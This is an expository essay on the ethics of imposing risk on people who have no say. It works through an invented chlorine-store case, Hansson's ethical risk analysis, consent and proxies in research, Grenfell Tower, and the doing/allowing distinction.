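# Weighing precaution against inaction when the people at risk have no say

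## The decision and the people in it

A precaution is a step someone takes before harm occurs to make it less likely or less severe. Most precautions raise little moral difficulty. A homeowner who buys a smoke alarm weighs her own money against her own safety, and she suffers if she judges badly. The decision is morally harder for a landlord whose tenants sleep in the building, because he pays the small sum for the alarm while they face a small extra chance of death without it. Philosophers, lawyers, economists and safety engineers have all written about such decisions, which also arise in chemical plants, on roads and in trials of new technologies.

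In such decisions, the precaution is a small but certain burden, while the harm is grave but will probably never happen. Skipping the precaution therefore usually does no harm, and someone who takes it can seldom point to a person whose life it saved. The people deciding are also not the ones who might die, so a landlord has much less self-interest in being careful than a homeowner does.

### Three roles

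Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, and his colleague Hélène Hermansson proposed that anyone analysing a risk should first sort the people concerned by role. The decider chooses whether to run the risk or take the precaution, the beneficiary gains from the risky activity or from the money saved on safety, and the risk-bearer comes to harm if things go wrong. Hansson (2018) called these roles "distinct but compatible" in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, and Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026) explain in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* that one person may therefore hold two of them, or all three, as the homeowner does.

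Some accounts describe only two parties. *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, for example, models a risk-imposer who introduces a risk and a risk-bearer who lives with it. That is enough for a doctor and a patient, but it leaves out a lot in a company, where a salaried manager may make the choice and shareholders may profit from it.

After the sorting, the next step in Hansson's method is to look for troubling combinations of roles. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025), which applies the method to a blockchain technology, identifies two. In one, people decide and benefit without a matching share of the danger, which encourages risk-taking and weakens accountability. In the other, people bear the danger but neither benefit nor have a say. The two often occur together, since a risk that the decider escapes falls on someone else. In a milder combination, people share in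 both the danger and the benefit but have no power over the decision, like tenants who pay a lower rent because their building has no alarms.

Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, define a risk imposition broadly, as creating or raising the likelihood of something bad happening to another person. One of their examples comes from Chandler, Arizona, where in 2018 some residents threw rocks at Google's experimental self-driving cars and slashed their tyres. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to be part of a test. The cars did not physically harm the protesters, although an experimental self-driving car killed a woman in nearby Tempe. The philosopher Judith Thomson called a risk that never turns into harm a "pure risk", and Maheshwari and Nyholm hold that people can have a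 complaint about pure risks too.

Some risks are imposed on people, while others are chosen, as a climber's are. *Toward a Responsibility-Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk* discusses the philosopher Carl Cranor's criteria for acceptable risk. Cranor says people routinely blur this distinction by speaking as if every risk were "taken". He wants to keep the two kinds separate because a higher level of risk seems acceptable when the person who might suffer has chosen it.

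### A chlorine store beside a town

In an invented case, a firm stores chlorine beside a town of 10,000 people. A leak would kill 20 residents, and the chance of one is 1 in 1,000 each year. The firm could install a shut-off valve that costs 200,000, lasts 20 years and cuts the yearly chance to 1 in 10,000. The firm's managers are the deciders, its owners and customers are the main beneficiaries, and the residents are the risk-bearers. A resident who works at the plant is also a beneficiary, and a manager who lives in the town holds all three roles, though he bears only a ten-thousandth of the total risk.

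The standard measure of what is at stake is the expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. When the harm is death, the expected loss is the expected number of deaths. Professional risk analysts often use "risk" to mean expected loss, a usage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Risk* (2007) traces to an influential American study of reactor safety from 1975. In everyday speech, a risk is something bad that may or may not happen.

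Without the valve, the expected number of deaths is 1/1,000 × 20 = 0.02 a year, or 0.4 over the valve's 20-year life. With the valve, it is 1/10,000 × 20 = 0.002 a year, or 0.04 over 20 years. The valve is therefore expected to prevent 0.36 deaths.

If everyone in town is equally exposed, a release has a 20 in 10,000, or 1 in 500, chance of killing any given resident. The yearly chance of a release is 1 in 1,000, so each resident's yearly risk of being killed by one is 1 in 500,000, or 2 in a million.

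| | Without the valve | With the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a release, per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths, per year | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Expected deaths, over 20 years | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Each resident's chance of being killed, per year | 2 in a million | 2 in 10 million |

The figure of 0.36 deaths prevented is easiest to understand across many plants. If 1,000 towns had such a store, valves at all of them would prevent about 360 deaths over 20 years. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, makes the same point with seat belts. If compulsory belts bring a region's expected road deaths down from 400 a year to 300, about 100 people a year will survive who would otherwise have died, because chance evens out over so many accidents. It does not even out at a single plant, where either 20 people die or none do. Hansson concludes that for a rare event taken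 in isolation there is no compelling reason to go by expected loss. Doing so becomes more reasonable when the decision is one of many that a regulator settles by one rule.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reasons this way about a similar case in its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, the yearly chance is 1 in 100,000, and the plant will run for 25 years, so the expected deaths come to 0.005. The store in the invented case is a hundred times as likely to have its accident in any year as HSE's plant, so the argument for the valve starts from a fairly dangerous site. The invented case also leaves out injuries, which make up more than a quarter of the money value of removing the risk in HSE's example, and to that extent it understates what the valve is worth.

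The valve has real counterparts. In *Emergency Shutdown Systems for Chlorine Transfer* (2007), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) compared two accidents in which a hose burst while workers were unloading chlorine from a railcar. At Festus, Missouri, in 2002, detectors sensed the leak and operators pressed the emergency button, but the shut-off valves stayed open. About 48,000 pounds of chlorine escaped, 63 residents sought medical evaluation and three were hospitalized. At Baton Rouge, Louisiana, in 2005, an operator closed the valves remotely in under a minute. Some contractors inhaled chlorine and needed treatment, but the company found no chlorine at its property line.

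Two accidents are too few to show how much a valve reduces the danger. The CSB reports no deaths in either, so the hypothetical release is much worse than the one at Festus. The comparison does show that the precaution includes upkeep. Workers at Festus had pressed the shutdown button every day, but the firm did not require anyone to check that the valves had closed. The figure of 1 in 10,000 therefore applies only to a valve that somebody tests. Firms also don't always buy such a valve. Of the roughly 30 bulk users of chlorine whom the CSB's investigators contacted, about 30 percent relied solely on a simpler device inside the railcar, which closes only when the flow is very large and is unlikely to stop a small or moderate leak.

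### Two ways to be wrong

Whoever decides about a precaution can make two errors. One is a missed danger, which means leaving out a precaution that was needed. The other is a needless precaution, which means taking one that was not. Statisticians call the first a type II error, or false negative, and the second a type I error, or false positive. In the chlorine case, the danger is "real" if the valve would stop a release at some time in the 20 years.

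| | Danger real | Danger not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm installs the valve** | 200,000 spent, 20 lives saved | Needless precaution: 200,000 spent, no lives saved |
| **Firm leaves the valve out** | Missed danger: 20 people die | Nothing spent, nobody dies |

A false alarm and a missed danger do very unequal harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a suspected defect in an aircraft engine, where it is plainly better to delay the flight and find the engine sound than to take off and find it defective. Science usually guards against the opposite error by putting the burden of proof on whoever claims that an effect exists, because a false discovery misleads everyone who builds on it. The Encyclopedia defends this practice within science. The same burden of proof can be the wrong standard for a practical decision. If the first tests of a new chemical give reason to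 suspect that it is poisonous but fall short of proof, a regulator who waits for proof has in effect decided that a missed danger is the less serious mistake.

The firm need not buy the valve just because 20 deaths are much worse than a bill for 200,000, since the table contains no probabilities. Its entries would be the same if the chance of a release were one in a billion, and a firm that reasoned from them alone would have to pay for protection against every fatal accident anyone could imagine. The chance that the valve will save anyone is 20 × (1/1,000 − 1/10,000), or 1.8 percent.

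A manager would also be wrong to conclude from that last figure that the valve is almost sure to be a waste, a mistake people often make after the event. Hansson describes an engineer who must decide whether to reinforce a bridge before a single heavy load crosses it. Without the work, there is a 50 percent chance that the bridge will collapse. She doesn't reinforce it, and the load gets across. If we judged her choice only by what happened, we would have to call it right, but hardly anyone would. Calling a precaution "needless" is also a judgment made in hindsight. It doesn't imply that the person who took the precaution was at fault, and a run of years without an accident is poor evidence that leaving it out was sensible.

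So whoever decides has to weigh the harm from each error by its probability. The errors also harm different people. The firm pays for a needless valve, while a missed danger kills residents. Managers who are affected only by the expense will tend to underestimate the chance of a release or not look into it. The opposite bias is also possible. An inspector who would be blamed for a disaster but doesn't pay for the valves has reason to demand too many.

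### What expected loss leaves out

Even a perfectly impartial calculation would leave out some of what people care about, including intention and consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, no probability calculation obviously captures the difference between deliberately dropping a brick on someone from a tall building and dropping one without first checking that nobody is below.

It also matters how benefits and harms are distributed. Hansson imagines a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population outweigh the total damage to health. The neighbours bear all of the damage and receive only a small part of the benefit. If we only add up benefits and harms, the factory is acceptable, because a large enough gain to one person can always make up for a loss to another.

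Hansson's hardest case is a gas leak in a chemical plant. The manager can either send in the only competent repairman, who will then have a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion, or vent the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Sending the repairman in has an expected loss of 0.9 deaths, compared with 10 for venting the gas, so a manager who minimises expected loss would send him in. Hansson does not deny that this would probably save lives, but he argues that a rational decider may still refuse because it is unfair to the repairman and overrides his rights. Many readers will find it hard to accept about ten deaths on those grounds. The example is more useful for showing that something besides the number of expected deaths matters than for showing how much it matters.

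Hansson starts instead from a presumption that each person has a right not to be put at risk by others. The right has to give way fairly often, since otherwise any resident could forbid everyone else to drive through town. He calls the problem of deciding when it gives way the "exemption problem". He provisionally answers that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. What counts as "equitable" is largely unspecified, but the proposal changes what the chlorine firm has to prove. The firm must give sufficient reasons why this particular resident should live beside the store, whereas the usual rule requires it to show only that the store does more good than harm overall.

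### The questions in order

Someone in the firm's position has seven questions to answer. The order matters because the early answers determine how demanding the later questions should be. For instance, if every resident had knowingly agreed to live beside the store without a valve, the fourth question would hardly arise.

1. Who bears the risk, and can the decider ask them? The 10,000 residents include children, and over 20 years some people will move in who have not yet heard of the town.
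2. Does a firm that leaves out the valve harm the residents, or does it merely fail to help them? Most moral views and legal systems treat harming as the more serious matter.
3. Is the precaution worth its cost? The answer turns on the threshold probability, the reduction in the chance of harm at which a precaution just pays for itself.
4. How much stricter should the test be when the people at risk have not agreed?
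5. Could the decider justify the choice to each resident separately, including the one with most to lose?
6. What do the risks come to when many firms, or one firm many times over, make the same choice? A yearly chance of 2 in a million is slight, but the store may not be the only hazard in town.
7. Whom does the precaution itself hurt? If the firm responded to the danger by keeping less chlorine on site, for example, it would need more frequent deliveries, and the people along the route would bear some of the risk instead.

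## Identify who is exposed and whether they can be asked

The chlorine firm cannot work out what it owes the 10,000 residents until it knows what each of them gets from the store and how much say each has. To help find this out, Hermansson and Hansson turned their three roles into seven questions, which they tested on railway risks. All seven fall under the first question on the firm's own list. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand apply the seven questions to small nuclear reactors, but they fit the chlorine store just as well.

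| Hermansson and Hansson's question | Answer for the store without a valve |
|---|---|
| How far do the risk-bearers benefit from the risk? | Employees earn wages there. Most other residents gain little or nothing. |
| Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? | Doubtful, since the firm keeps the 200,000 and the town runs the risk. |
| Could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair? | If the firm shared out the whole saving, each resident would get 20, or 1 for each year of risk. |
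| How far do the risk-bearers decide about the risk? | Hardly at all. |
| Do they have all the relevant information? | They may know about the chlorine, but few will know that a valve is missing. |
| Are there risk-bearers whom nobody can inform or include? | Yes: small children, and people who have yet to move in or be born. |
| Does the decider benefit from other people's exposure? | Yes, if the managers' pay depends on keeping costs down. |

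The list doesn't produce a verdict. Hermansson and Hansson accept that what counts as a fair distribution depends on one's moral theory, and they invite others to change or add questions. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand read the fairness question as also covering a person's other risks, so that people who already live with one hazard do not keep facing more.

It can also be hard to say who is deciding. A factory in one country may ship a small reactor as a finished module to a buyer in another, where safety rules differ. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) puts five of the seven questions to designers of automated vehicles, and notes that the roles on a road shift and overlap. It recommends answering the questions anyway, partly because designers who have done so can better justify the vehicle's behaviour after a crash.

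Hansson's later method has three steps, of which the first two are the sorting by role and the search for troubling combinations. The chlorine store has both deciders who escape the danger and risk-bearers who neither gain nor decide, since most of its managers may live elsewhere and most residents don't work there. The last step is ethical deliberation, for which Hansson names four topics:

- **Individual weighing** compares risk and benefit for one person at a time. A resident on the plant's payroll may come out ahead while her neighbour loses.
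- **Distribution** concerns the pattern across everyone, such as whether the poorest streets are the closest to the tank.
- **Rights** concern whether a resident has a claim against being exposed that a larger total benefit doesn't cancel.
- **Power** concerns who could have forced a different decision.

Hansson also considers experts and journalists at this stage. The consultant who put the chance of a release at 1 in 1,000 greatly influenced the decision without making it, benefiting from it or bearing the risk. The firm still needs the consultant's figure because the method supplements an ordinary risk analysis.

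### Four ways of having no say

"They had no say" can describe quite different situations, and each calls for a different remedy.

Some people have no say because nobody asked them, like the family in Chandler whose son was nearly hit by a self-driving car. They could have understood the question and answered it. The remedy is to tell them about the risk and hear their views before the decision is settled.

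Other people are consulted but have no power over the decision. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, cites American rules for emergency research, which let doctors test a treatment on patients who cannot consent. Researchers must first consult the local community, and the regulator expects them to consider what they hear, but they need not comply with it. International guidelines for medical research advise the parties to settle in advance who will have the final say, which at least lets people know how much their answer will count.

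Steel also describes a trial planned in Cambodia in the early 2000s to test whether a drug prevents HIV infection in sex workers. The researchers held many public meetings. One sticking point was the demand for insurance after the trial, because the American funder could not commit money beyond the trial's end. The team pursued the matter out of public view, so to people at the meetings it looked much as if the request had been ignored, and they came away from one uninformative meeting after another feeling stonewalled. The authorities cancelled the trial amid a wider controversy and some lurid rumours.

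A third group can object but cannot leave. Decision-makers sometimes treat staying as agreement, which is plausible only if leaving is a real option. In discussing employers and employees, *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships* makes the related point that how much room a person has to reflect depends on her relationship with whoever imposes the risk, and that this affects whether her consent is valid.

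Decision-makers can sometimes give the people at risk a way out. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* examined 129 projects that process transactions outside the main Ethereum blockchain. In about 86 percent of them, the operators could change the software instantly, without giving users who disliked the change time to withdraw their money. In about half, the operators could freeze withdrawals. These users risk only money, and most can choose another service. Leaving is much harder for a tenant who would need to find a new home, job and school.

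Finally, some of those at risk cannot speak for themselves. A small child cannot weigh a yearly risk of 2 in a million, and someone born in the plant's fifteenth year cannot object in its first year. Chlorine would also poison animals, which can't take part in any procedure. For all of them, the choice is to have someone speak for them or to keep them away from the danger. Researchers who deliberately infect volunteers with a disease take the second option when they exclude pregnant women. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* gives the risk to the unborn child as a reason for this exclusion.

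### Why a patient's veto does not transfer

Medicine has a well-tested way to avoid imposing risk. A doctor explains a treatment and its risks, and goes ahead only if the patient agrees. This works because the doctor knows who the patient is and can treat one person without treating the next. A firm that stores chlorine in a town exposes everyone there to the risk, so if one resident refuses, the firm cannot exempt her and keep the tank for the others.

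Hansson gives three reasons why informed consent fails for groups of this kind. The firm can't say precisely whose consent it needs, because nobody knows exactly whom a gas cloud might reach. It is also unrealistic to let every affected person veto an engineering project, as a patient can veto treatment. His most important objection is that a request for consent comes too late. People can only accept or refuse a finished proposal, when they might have had more influence by helping to shape the alternatives. If the firm asks residents only whether they accept the store, they get no chance to suggest a valve, a smaller tank or a different site. He allows that consent may still suit a company's dealings with individual customers and employees.

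The veto problem is severe even when nearly everyone agrees. Suppose each of the 10,000 residents independently has a 99.9 percent chance of saying yes. The chance that all of them say yes is about 1 in 22,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that if everyone held such vetoes, the result would be "a society of stalemates". The firm could relax the rule and go ahead with 99 percent approval, but 100 people would then live with a risk they had refused. Even if the vote was fair, those people haven't consented in the way a patient does.

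Medical consent would be a poor model for decisions about technology even if scale were no obstacle. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, points out that patients rarely dispute the purpose of medicine because they want to get well, so a consent form can concentrate on the risks of one treatment. People do dispute the purpose of technologies, as when opponents of new mobile phone masts complained that the older masts were good enough for calls and messages and that the new ones provided only luxuries.

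Asveld argues that medical risks are also easier to state, because researchers test new treatments under controlled conditions and qualified professionals decide who receives them. Most technologies spread through society without such controls, and experts estimating their risks have to rely on partly moral or social assumptions. Asveld concludes that consent to technology needs a fuller procedure than consent to medicine, including whether the technology is needed at all, but that each individual's answer should be less decisive. That seems right for the chlorine store, but it doesn't settle how much a resident's objection should count if it isn't a veto.

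### Bystanders in medical research

Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial endangers people outside it. If they infect a consenting volunteer with a disease, she might pass it to a neighbour who never agreed to the risk. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* notes that American federal research rules mention no duty to minimise risks to anyone except research subjects. Some writers have concluded that researchers and ethics committees perhaps should not consider risks to anyone else. Others reply that researchers, like everyone, should avoid causing harm, and so should deal with any risk to outsiders that they can identify and prevent.

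The case for also asking bystanders for consent rests on equality. The bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch points out that a participant can refuse, while American standards set no specific limit on the risk to a bystander and don't require her consent. There seems to be no good reason to give less protection to someone who never volunteered. One writer has therefore called for the consent of anyone who might be affected by a release of genetically modified insects.

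An alternative is to make the risk so low that consent is unnecessary. According to a commissioned report on proposed Zika infection studies, risks to third parties are reasonable only if researchers can bring them close to zero, since these people generally can't know about the risks, protect themselves or agree. *Human infection challenge studies* describes how researchers might do this, through strict laboratory safety and by keeping participants in an inpatient unit while they are contagious. This puts the burden of the precaution on the volunteers, who spend that time in isolation.

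Steel rejects the demand that trials obtain bystanders' consent. Almost any trial affects outsiders somehow, if only by making it harder to park near the clinic, and participants are entitled to refuse even minimal burdens. If bystanders had the same protection, one driver who objected to the parking could stop a trial, even halfway through. Steel's second argument does not depend on inconvenience. Suppose a man must either go for a drive, which slightly raises a pedestrian's risk of death, or stay at home, which slightly raises the risk that his floor collapses onto the neighbour below. If the pedestrian and the neighbour could each veto the risk to themselves, and both did, he would have no permissible option.

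This refutes a universal right of refusal but does little to weaken the near-zero standard, which concerns serious risks rather than matters like parking. It also doesn't show that researchers can skip asking when the danger is grave and only a few people face it, such as the members of a volunteer's household. The standard's weakness is that nobody has put a number on "near zero." The valve would cut each resident's yearly risk from the chlorine to 2 in 10 million, and the residents and the firm could easily disagree about whether that is close enough to zero.

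### Majorities, representatives and proxies

If the firm cannot get each person's consent, it needs a substitute, and the most familiar one is a vote. If 6,000 residents vote for the store and 4,000 against, the decision has backing that the managers alone could not give it. But a majority can vote to benefit itself and endanger others, and the result depends on who may vote. Suppose only the 500 people nearest the tank are in serious danger. In a vote of the whole town, the other residents could outvote them, while a vote of the 500 alone would exclude the town's workers and the plant's customers, who also have something to lose.

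Steel raises the same difficulty about giving a community authority over research conducted within it. He discusses a French trial of an antibiotic for preventing sexually transmitted infections in gay men. The results mattered to gay men who were not in the trial, which seems to give them a claim to influence it. But infections and resistant bacteria spread through the whole population, so the same reasoning gives everyone else a claim too. He therefore prefers elected governments as representatives, because they consult the widest range of people by a procedure that most of us already accept. On his account, researchers who comply with the law of a democratic state have the community's permission.

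One objection is that governments have often failed the people with the least power. Steel accepts that some states cannot speak for some of their communities, but he wants to keep these exceptions narrow because every state has marginalised groups. If that alone voided a state's permission for research, it would also void its rules on food safety, housing and fire. This argument is a good reason not to dismiss representation altogether, but a weaker reason for a decider to stop at legal compliance, because legislators may never have considered the risk in question. Steel also thinks consulting people directly can improve the quality of the permission, especially where democratic oversight is poor.

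A proxy speaks for someone who can't take part, as a parent does for a child. Steel compares a community without a legitimate government to an unconscious patient who has no family present. If the patient will wake in a few hours and the decision can wait, the doctors should wait. If delay is dangerous and almost anyone would want the treatment, they should go ahead in the patient's best interest. Steel's example of the second case is research on cheap reflective roof coatings that keep houses cool, since people with almost any values would want to avoid heatstroke. By the same reasoning, a proxy for the chlorine town's future children could ask for the valve without knowing anything about their values.

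Proxies have more trouble when the precaution significantly burdens the person they speak for, because reasonable people differ in how much they will give up for safety. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) sets out three options. A proxy might be free to use any reasonable attitude to risk, she might have to use one that morality requires when choosing for others, or she might have to defer to the attitude of the person concerned, which is impossible if that person doesn't exist yet.

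The philosopher Julian Jonker bases a proposal on these differences in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics* (2020). He imagines a rescuer who must get through a stranger's front door to save a life. The rescuer can kick the door down or blow it open with explosives, which carries a small chance of burning down the house. Even if the expected loss is the same, the owner may reasonably care much more about the worst case. A rescuer who treats the two methods as equivalent has replaced the owner's attitude to risk with his own.

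Jonker's Participation Principle therefore holds that there is reason to let a person take part in a decision to the extent that the decision imposes risk on her, taking part is practicable, and her participation will make the decision properly responsive to her attitude to risk. This gives her a claim to be involved, but not a veto. Under the principle, information alone isn't enough, because a resident who only receives a leaflet about the tank has no effect on what the firm does.

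Participation can be unreliable when one side has most of the power. Jonker describes a farmer who hires workers each season and can observe what they choose about safety. Workers who want to be hired again have a reason to appear less cautious than they are. For cases where participation is impracticable or unreliable, he adds the Vulnerability Veto, which is a rule for the decider rather than a power held by those at risk. Other things being equal, the decider must reject the option that imposes more risk on the vulnerable. He counts people as vulnerable if a single setback could push them into poverty. Between two options with the same expected effect on well-being, the decider must choose the one whose worst outcome is less bad.

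The rule applies only when other things are equal, so it would settle a choice between two equally priced sites for the tank if one were beside a district where families have no savings. It wouldn't by itself require the firm to buy the valve, which costs 200,000.

### Grenfell Tower

Grenfell Tower was a 24-storey block of mostly council flats in west London. It caught fire on 14 June 2017, and 72 people died, 18 of them children. A refurbishment completed the year before had covered the outside in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. The public inquiry found that these panels were the main reason the flames spread so fast.

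The local council owned the tower, and a tenant management organisation ran it and commissioned the work. The early plans had specified zinc cladding, and the switch to aluminium panels saved about £293,000, or a little over £2,000 a flat. That saving does not measure the cost of making the tower safe, because the danger lay in the panels' plastic core, and the manufacturer also sold a version with a fire-retardant core.

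Hansson's first step, sorting people by role, is unexpectedly difficult here. The management organisation was the client, but it relied on an architect, a main contractor and a cladding subcontractor. According to the inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, everyone involved in choosing the materials for the outside wall thought someone else was responsible for the materials' safety. The residents, who did not choose the panels, were beneficiaries as well as risk-bearers, because the refurbishment was meant to make their homes warmer.

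Some Grenfell Tower residents had been warning about fire for years. On the Grenfell Action Group blog, residents complained about problems such as access for fire engines, and in November 2016 they predicted that only a disaster with serious loss of life would expose the landlord's failings. The inquiry found that the management organisation had come to regard some residents as militant troublemakers, and blamed it for letting the relationship get so bad. These residents were asked and ignored, and many were also unable to leave, since a council tenant can't easily find another affordable home in London.

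Listening to them might not have kept the panels off the tower, because their warnings were about fire safety in general and they had little chance of knowing what was inside the cladding. The inquiry found that the manufacturer, Arconic, had deliberately concealed from the market how dangerous the panels were. But the complaints gave the landlord good reason to get an independent check of the building's fire safety, including the new walls.

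The residents' representatives failed them too. The council's building inspectors did not scrutinise the design properly, and the inquiry found that the responsible government department knew about the risks of combustible cladding by 2016 and failed to act. Steel could fairly reply that the refurbishment never had the community's permission in his sense, because the inquiry also found that the outside walls broke the building regulations, but the residents had no practical way to find that out before the fire.

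## Decide whether leaving out the precaution is harming or failing to help

Suppose the firm leaves out the valve, a hose bursts and 20 residents die. The managers might say they killed nobody, because the hose failed and they only failed to stop the gas. Most people think killing someone requires a far stronger justification than letting someone die. Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing harm. If leaving out the valve only allows harm, the firm owes the residents little more than a stranger who could have paid for a valve would owe them.

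### Where a missing precaution fits

The philosopher Philippa Foot distinguished four ways a person can be connected to a sequence of events that ends in harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, the person can start the sequence, keep it going when it would otherwise stop, remove a barrier that would have stopped it, or fail to step in. Foot counted the first two as doing harm and the other two as allowing it. She based the moral difference on rights. People have negative rights against interference and positive rights to aid, and interfering with someone usually requires more justification than withholding help.

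On Foot's scheme, the managers' defence depends on when the sequence begins. If it begins when the hose bursts, the firm failed to step in, but if it begins earlier, when the firm brings chlorine to the site, the firm started the sequence.

Warren Quinn, an American philosopher, asked instead whether a person's most direct contribution to the harm is an action or an inaction, and he allowed an object's action to count as the person's own. In his example, a passenger could stop a train before it crushes someone tied to the track, but lets it run on because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thinks the passenger kills, because the train is acting on his behalf. He would not say so if the passenger had some other reason for not stopping the train and wouldn't have minded someone else stopping it. The managers could therefore argue that they only failed to help, since they never wanted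 the gas to escape and would be glad for someone else to buy the valve.

Fiona Woollard's account makes the managers' defence harder to sustain. She asks whether an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts runs from a person's behaviour to an effect on something that belongs to the victim. The absence of a barrier normally counts only as a condition under which the chain runs. The missing valve is such an absence, and the managers' defence sounded plausible only because they talked about the valve and left out the chlorine. But the firm filled the tank, and the chlorine passes from there through the firm's hose into the residents' lungs, so the firm does harm.

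The same trick would excuse almost any carelessness. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person drops a brick off a building without looking. If the brick kills a passer-by, she could say that her only fault was not looking, which is an omission. But her fault was dropping the brick without looking, since she could have stood on the roof all day without looking and hurt nobody. She could have met her duty by checking the street or keeping hold of the brick, just as the firm can meet its duty by fitting a valve or storing no chlorine.

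This is the core of negligence as a moral idea. A negligent person acts without the care she owes to others, though she doesn't aim at harm and may not have thought of it. (The next section explains the courts' test for how much care that is.) Philosophers disagree about whether someone who never thought of the danger is to blame. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought it fair to blame her if she had the capacity and a fair opportunity to think about what she was doing. The philosopher Gideon Rosen holds that she is to blame only if her ignorance resulted from an earlier wrong she committed knowingly. Their dispute about blame doesn't change what she should have done. The firm at Festus should have had someone check that its valves closed, whether or not any manager had wondered about it.

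The low probability of a release doesn't help the managers either, because it doesn't turn doing harm into allowing it. A poisoner who adds small doses to her victim's meals kills him even if there was a 20 percent chance that he would survive. Probability does affect how strong a reason the firm has to act.

### Why the distinction might matter

Quinn defended the distinction by appealing to the idea that a person's body is his own. If others were allowed to injure or kill him whenever they would gain more than he would lose, he would have no real say over his body, which would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this doesn't explain why negative rights in particular deserve priority. Quinn's argument, she said, would support giving priority to rights over the upper half of the body just as well.

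Woollard tries to fill the gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that people can own their bodies and belongings only if they are protected from two kinds of intrusion. A rule against doing harm protects what is theirs from damage by other people, and a permission to allow harm keeps other people's needs from dictating how they must use it. Her argument is more convincing than Quinn's, partly because it explains why a duty to help strangers should have limits.

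Jonathan Bennett rejected the distinction. He thought people find killing worse than letting die mainly because killing is usually easier to avoid, and that there is no moral difference when both are equally easy to avoid. When a precaution is easy, his view and Woollard's mostly reach the same conclusion, since on either view, someone who could prevent a death by closing a tap has no good excuse for not doing so. Their conclusions diverge as the precaution becomes more burdensome.

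### Three positions a decider can be in

A decider may run the dangerous activity, may have inherited the hazard, or may be a bystander to someone else's.

| Position | With a brick | With chlorine | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the activity | She throws rubble off her roof | A firm stores chlorine without a valve | Not to harm |
| Inherited the hazard | She buys a house with a loose brick on the ledge | A developer buys a closed plant with a full tank | To make safe |
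| Bystander | She sees a brick slipping from a stranger's roof | A passing driver notices a hissing hose | To rescue at small cost |

The firm that runs the chlorine store has the most demanding duty. It can't complain that many small precautions add up to a heavy burden, because it decides how many hazards to create. If it opens ten stores, it needs ten valves, and it can pass the cost on to the customers who want the chlorine. If it can't afford the valve that safe storage requires, it shouldn't store chlorine beside a town.

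The inherited hazard is harder to classify. Nathan Hanna, an American philosopher, discusses someone who poisoned a teapot this morning and can still warn the man who will drink from it this afternoon. If she says nothing, she is not killing him now, but she is allowing herself to have killed him. Hanna's cases suggest that her duty is unusually strong but has limits. She seems required to warn him even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead. But she may not drive over an unconscious person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. A firm that filled its tank years ago and has only now learned of the danger is in much the same position, though it acted without malice.

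The developer didn't fill the tank, so this reasoning doesn't apply to him. He has a duty because he controls the site and nobody else can make the tank safe without his permission. He may also have paid less for the land because of the tank. Someone with no money who inherited the plant unwillingly has a weaker duty, perhaps only to warn the neighbours and let the authorities in.

It would be worse for the developer to take away protection that is already there. Jeff McMahan, another American philosopher, imagines that a man jumps from a burning building, a firefighter places a net under him, and an enemy removes it. McMahan says the enemy kills the man. He judges differently a man who learns that his accountant is about to give away a tenth of his income by mistake. If the man cancels the gift, he merely lets the people it would have saved die, because the aid was his own and had not yet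 taken effect. A developer who sold the previous owner's working valve for scrap while the tank was full would be more like the enemy than the man who cancels his gift. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat removing barriers as a separate category, called enabling harm. They think a person must make a greater sacrifice to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, but a smaller one than to avoid doing it.

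### The bystander and the endless small rescues

The passing driver who hears the hose hissing has no connection with the plant, but he can easily phone for help, and nearly everyone thinks he should. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer used a similar case, in which someone walking past a shallow pond can save a drowning child and would only get their clothes muddy. Many continental European countries, including France and Germany, make it a crime to ignore someone in such danger, while English law generally doesn't require a stranger to help.

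Ignoring an easy rescue may be as bad as killing. James Rachels described a man, Jones, who plans to drown his young cousin, finds the boy already unconscious in the bath, and watches him die. Rachels thought Jones behaved no better than a man who held his cousin under. Quinn could accept this and still distinguish harming from failing to help. He pointed out that the police can justify entering a home without permission more easily than other citizens can, yet an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse. Similarly, weaker reasons may be enough to justify failing to rescue someone than to justify harming them, but a bystander who has no reason at all can still do a very serious wrong.

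But small rescues can add up. If each takes ten minutes and the driver could make 50 a day, they would fill more than eight hours. Refusing any one of them looks indefensible, since a life matters far more than ten minutes, but someone who accepted them all would have little time for anything else.

One reply is to limit how much she must give in total, including what she has already given. But a fixed limit would allow her to walk past the pond because she had already saved enough children that year. Another reply is to share the work by paying taxes for inspectors and ambulances, so that a bystander usually needs only to report what she sees. This deals with most leaking hoses, but it leaves open what she should do when others fail to do their part.

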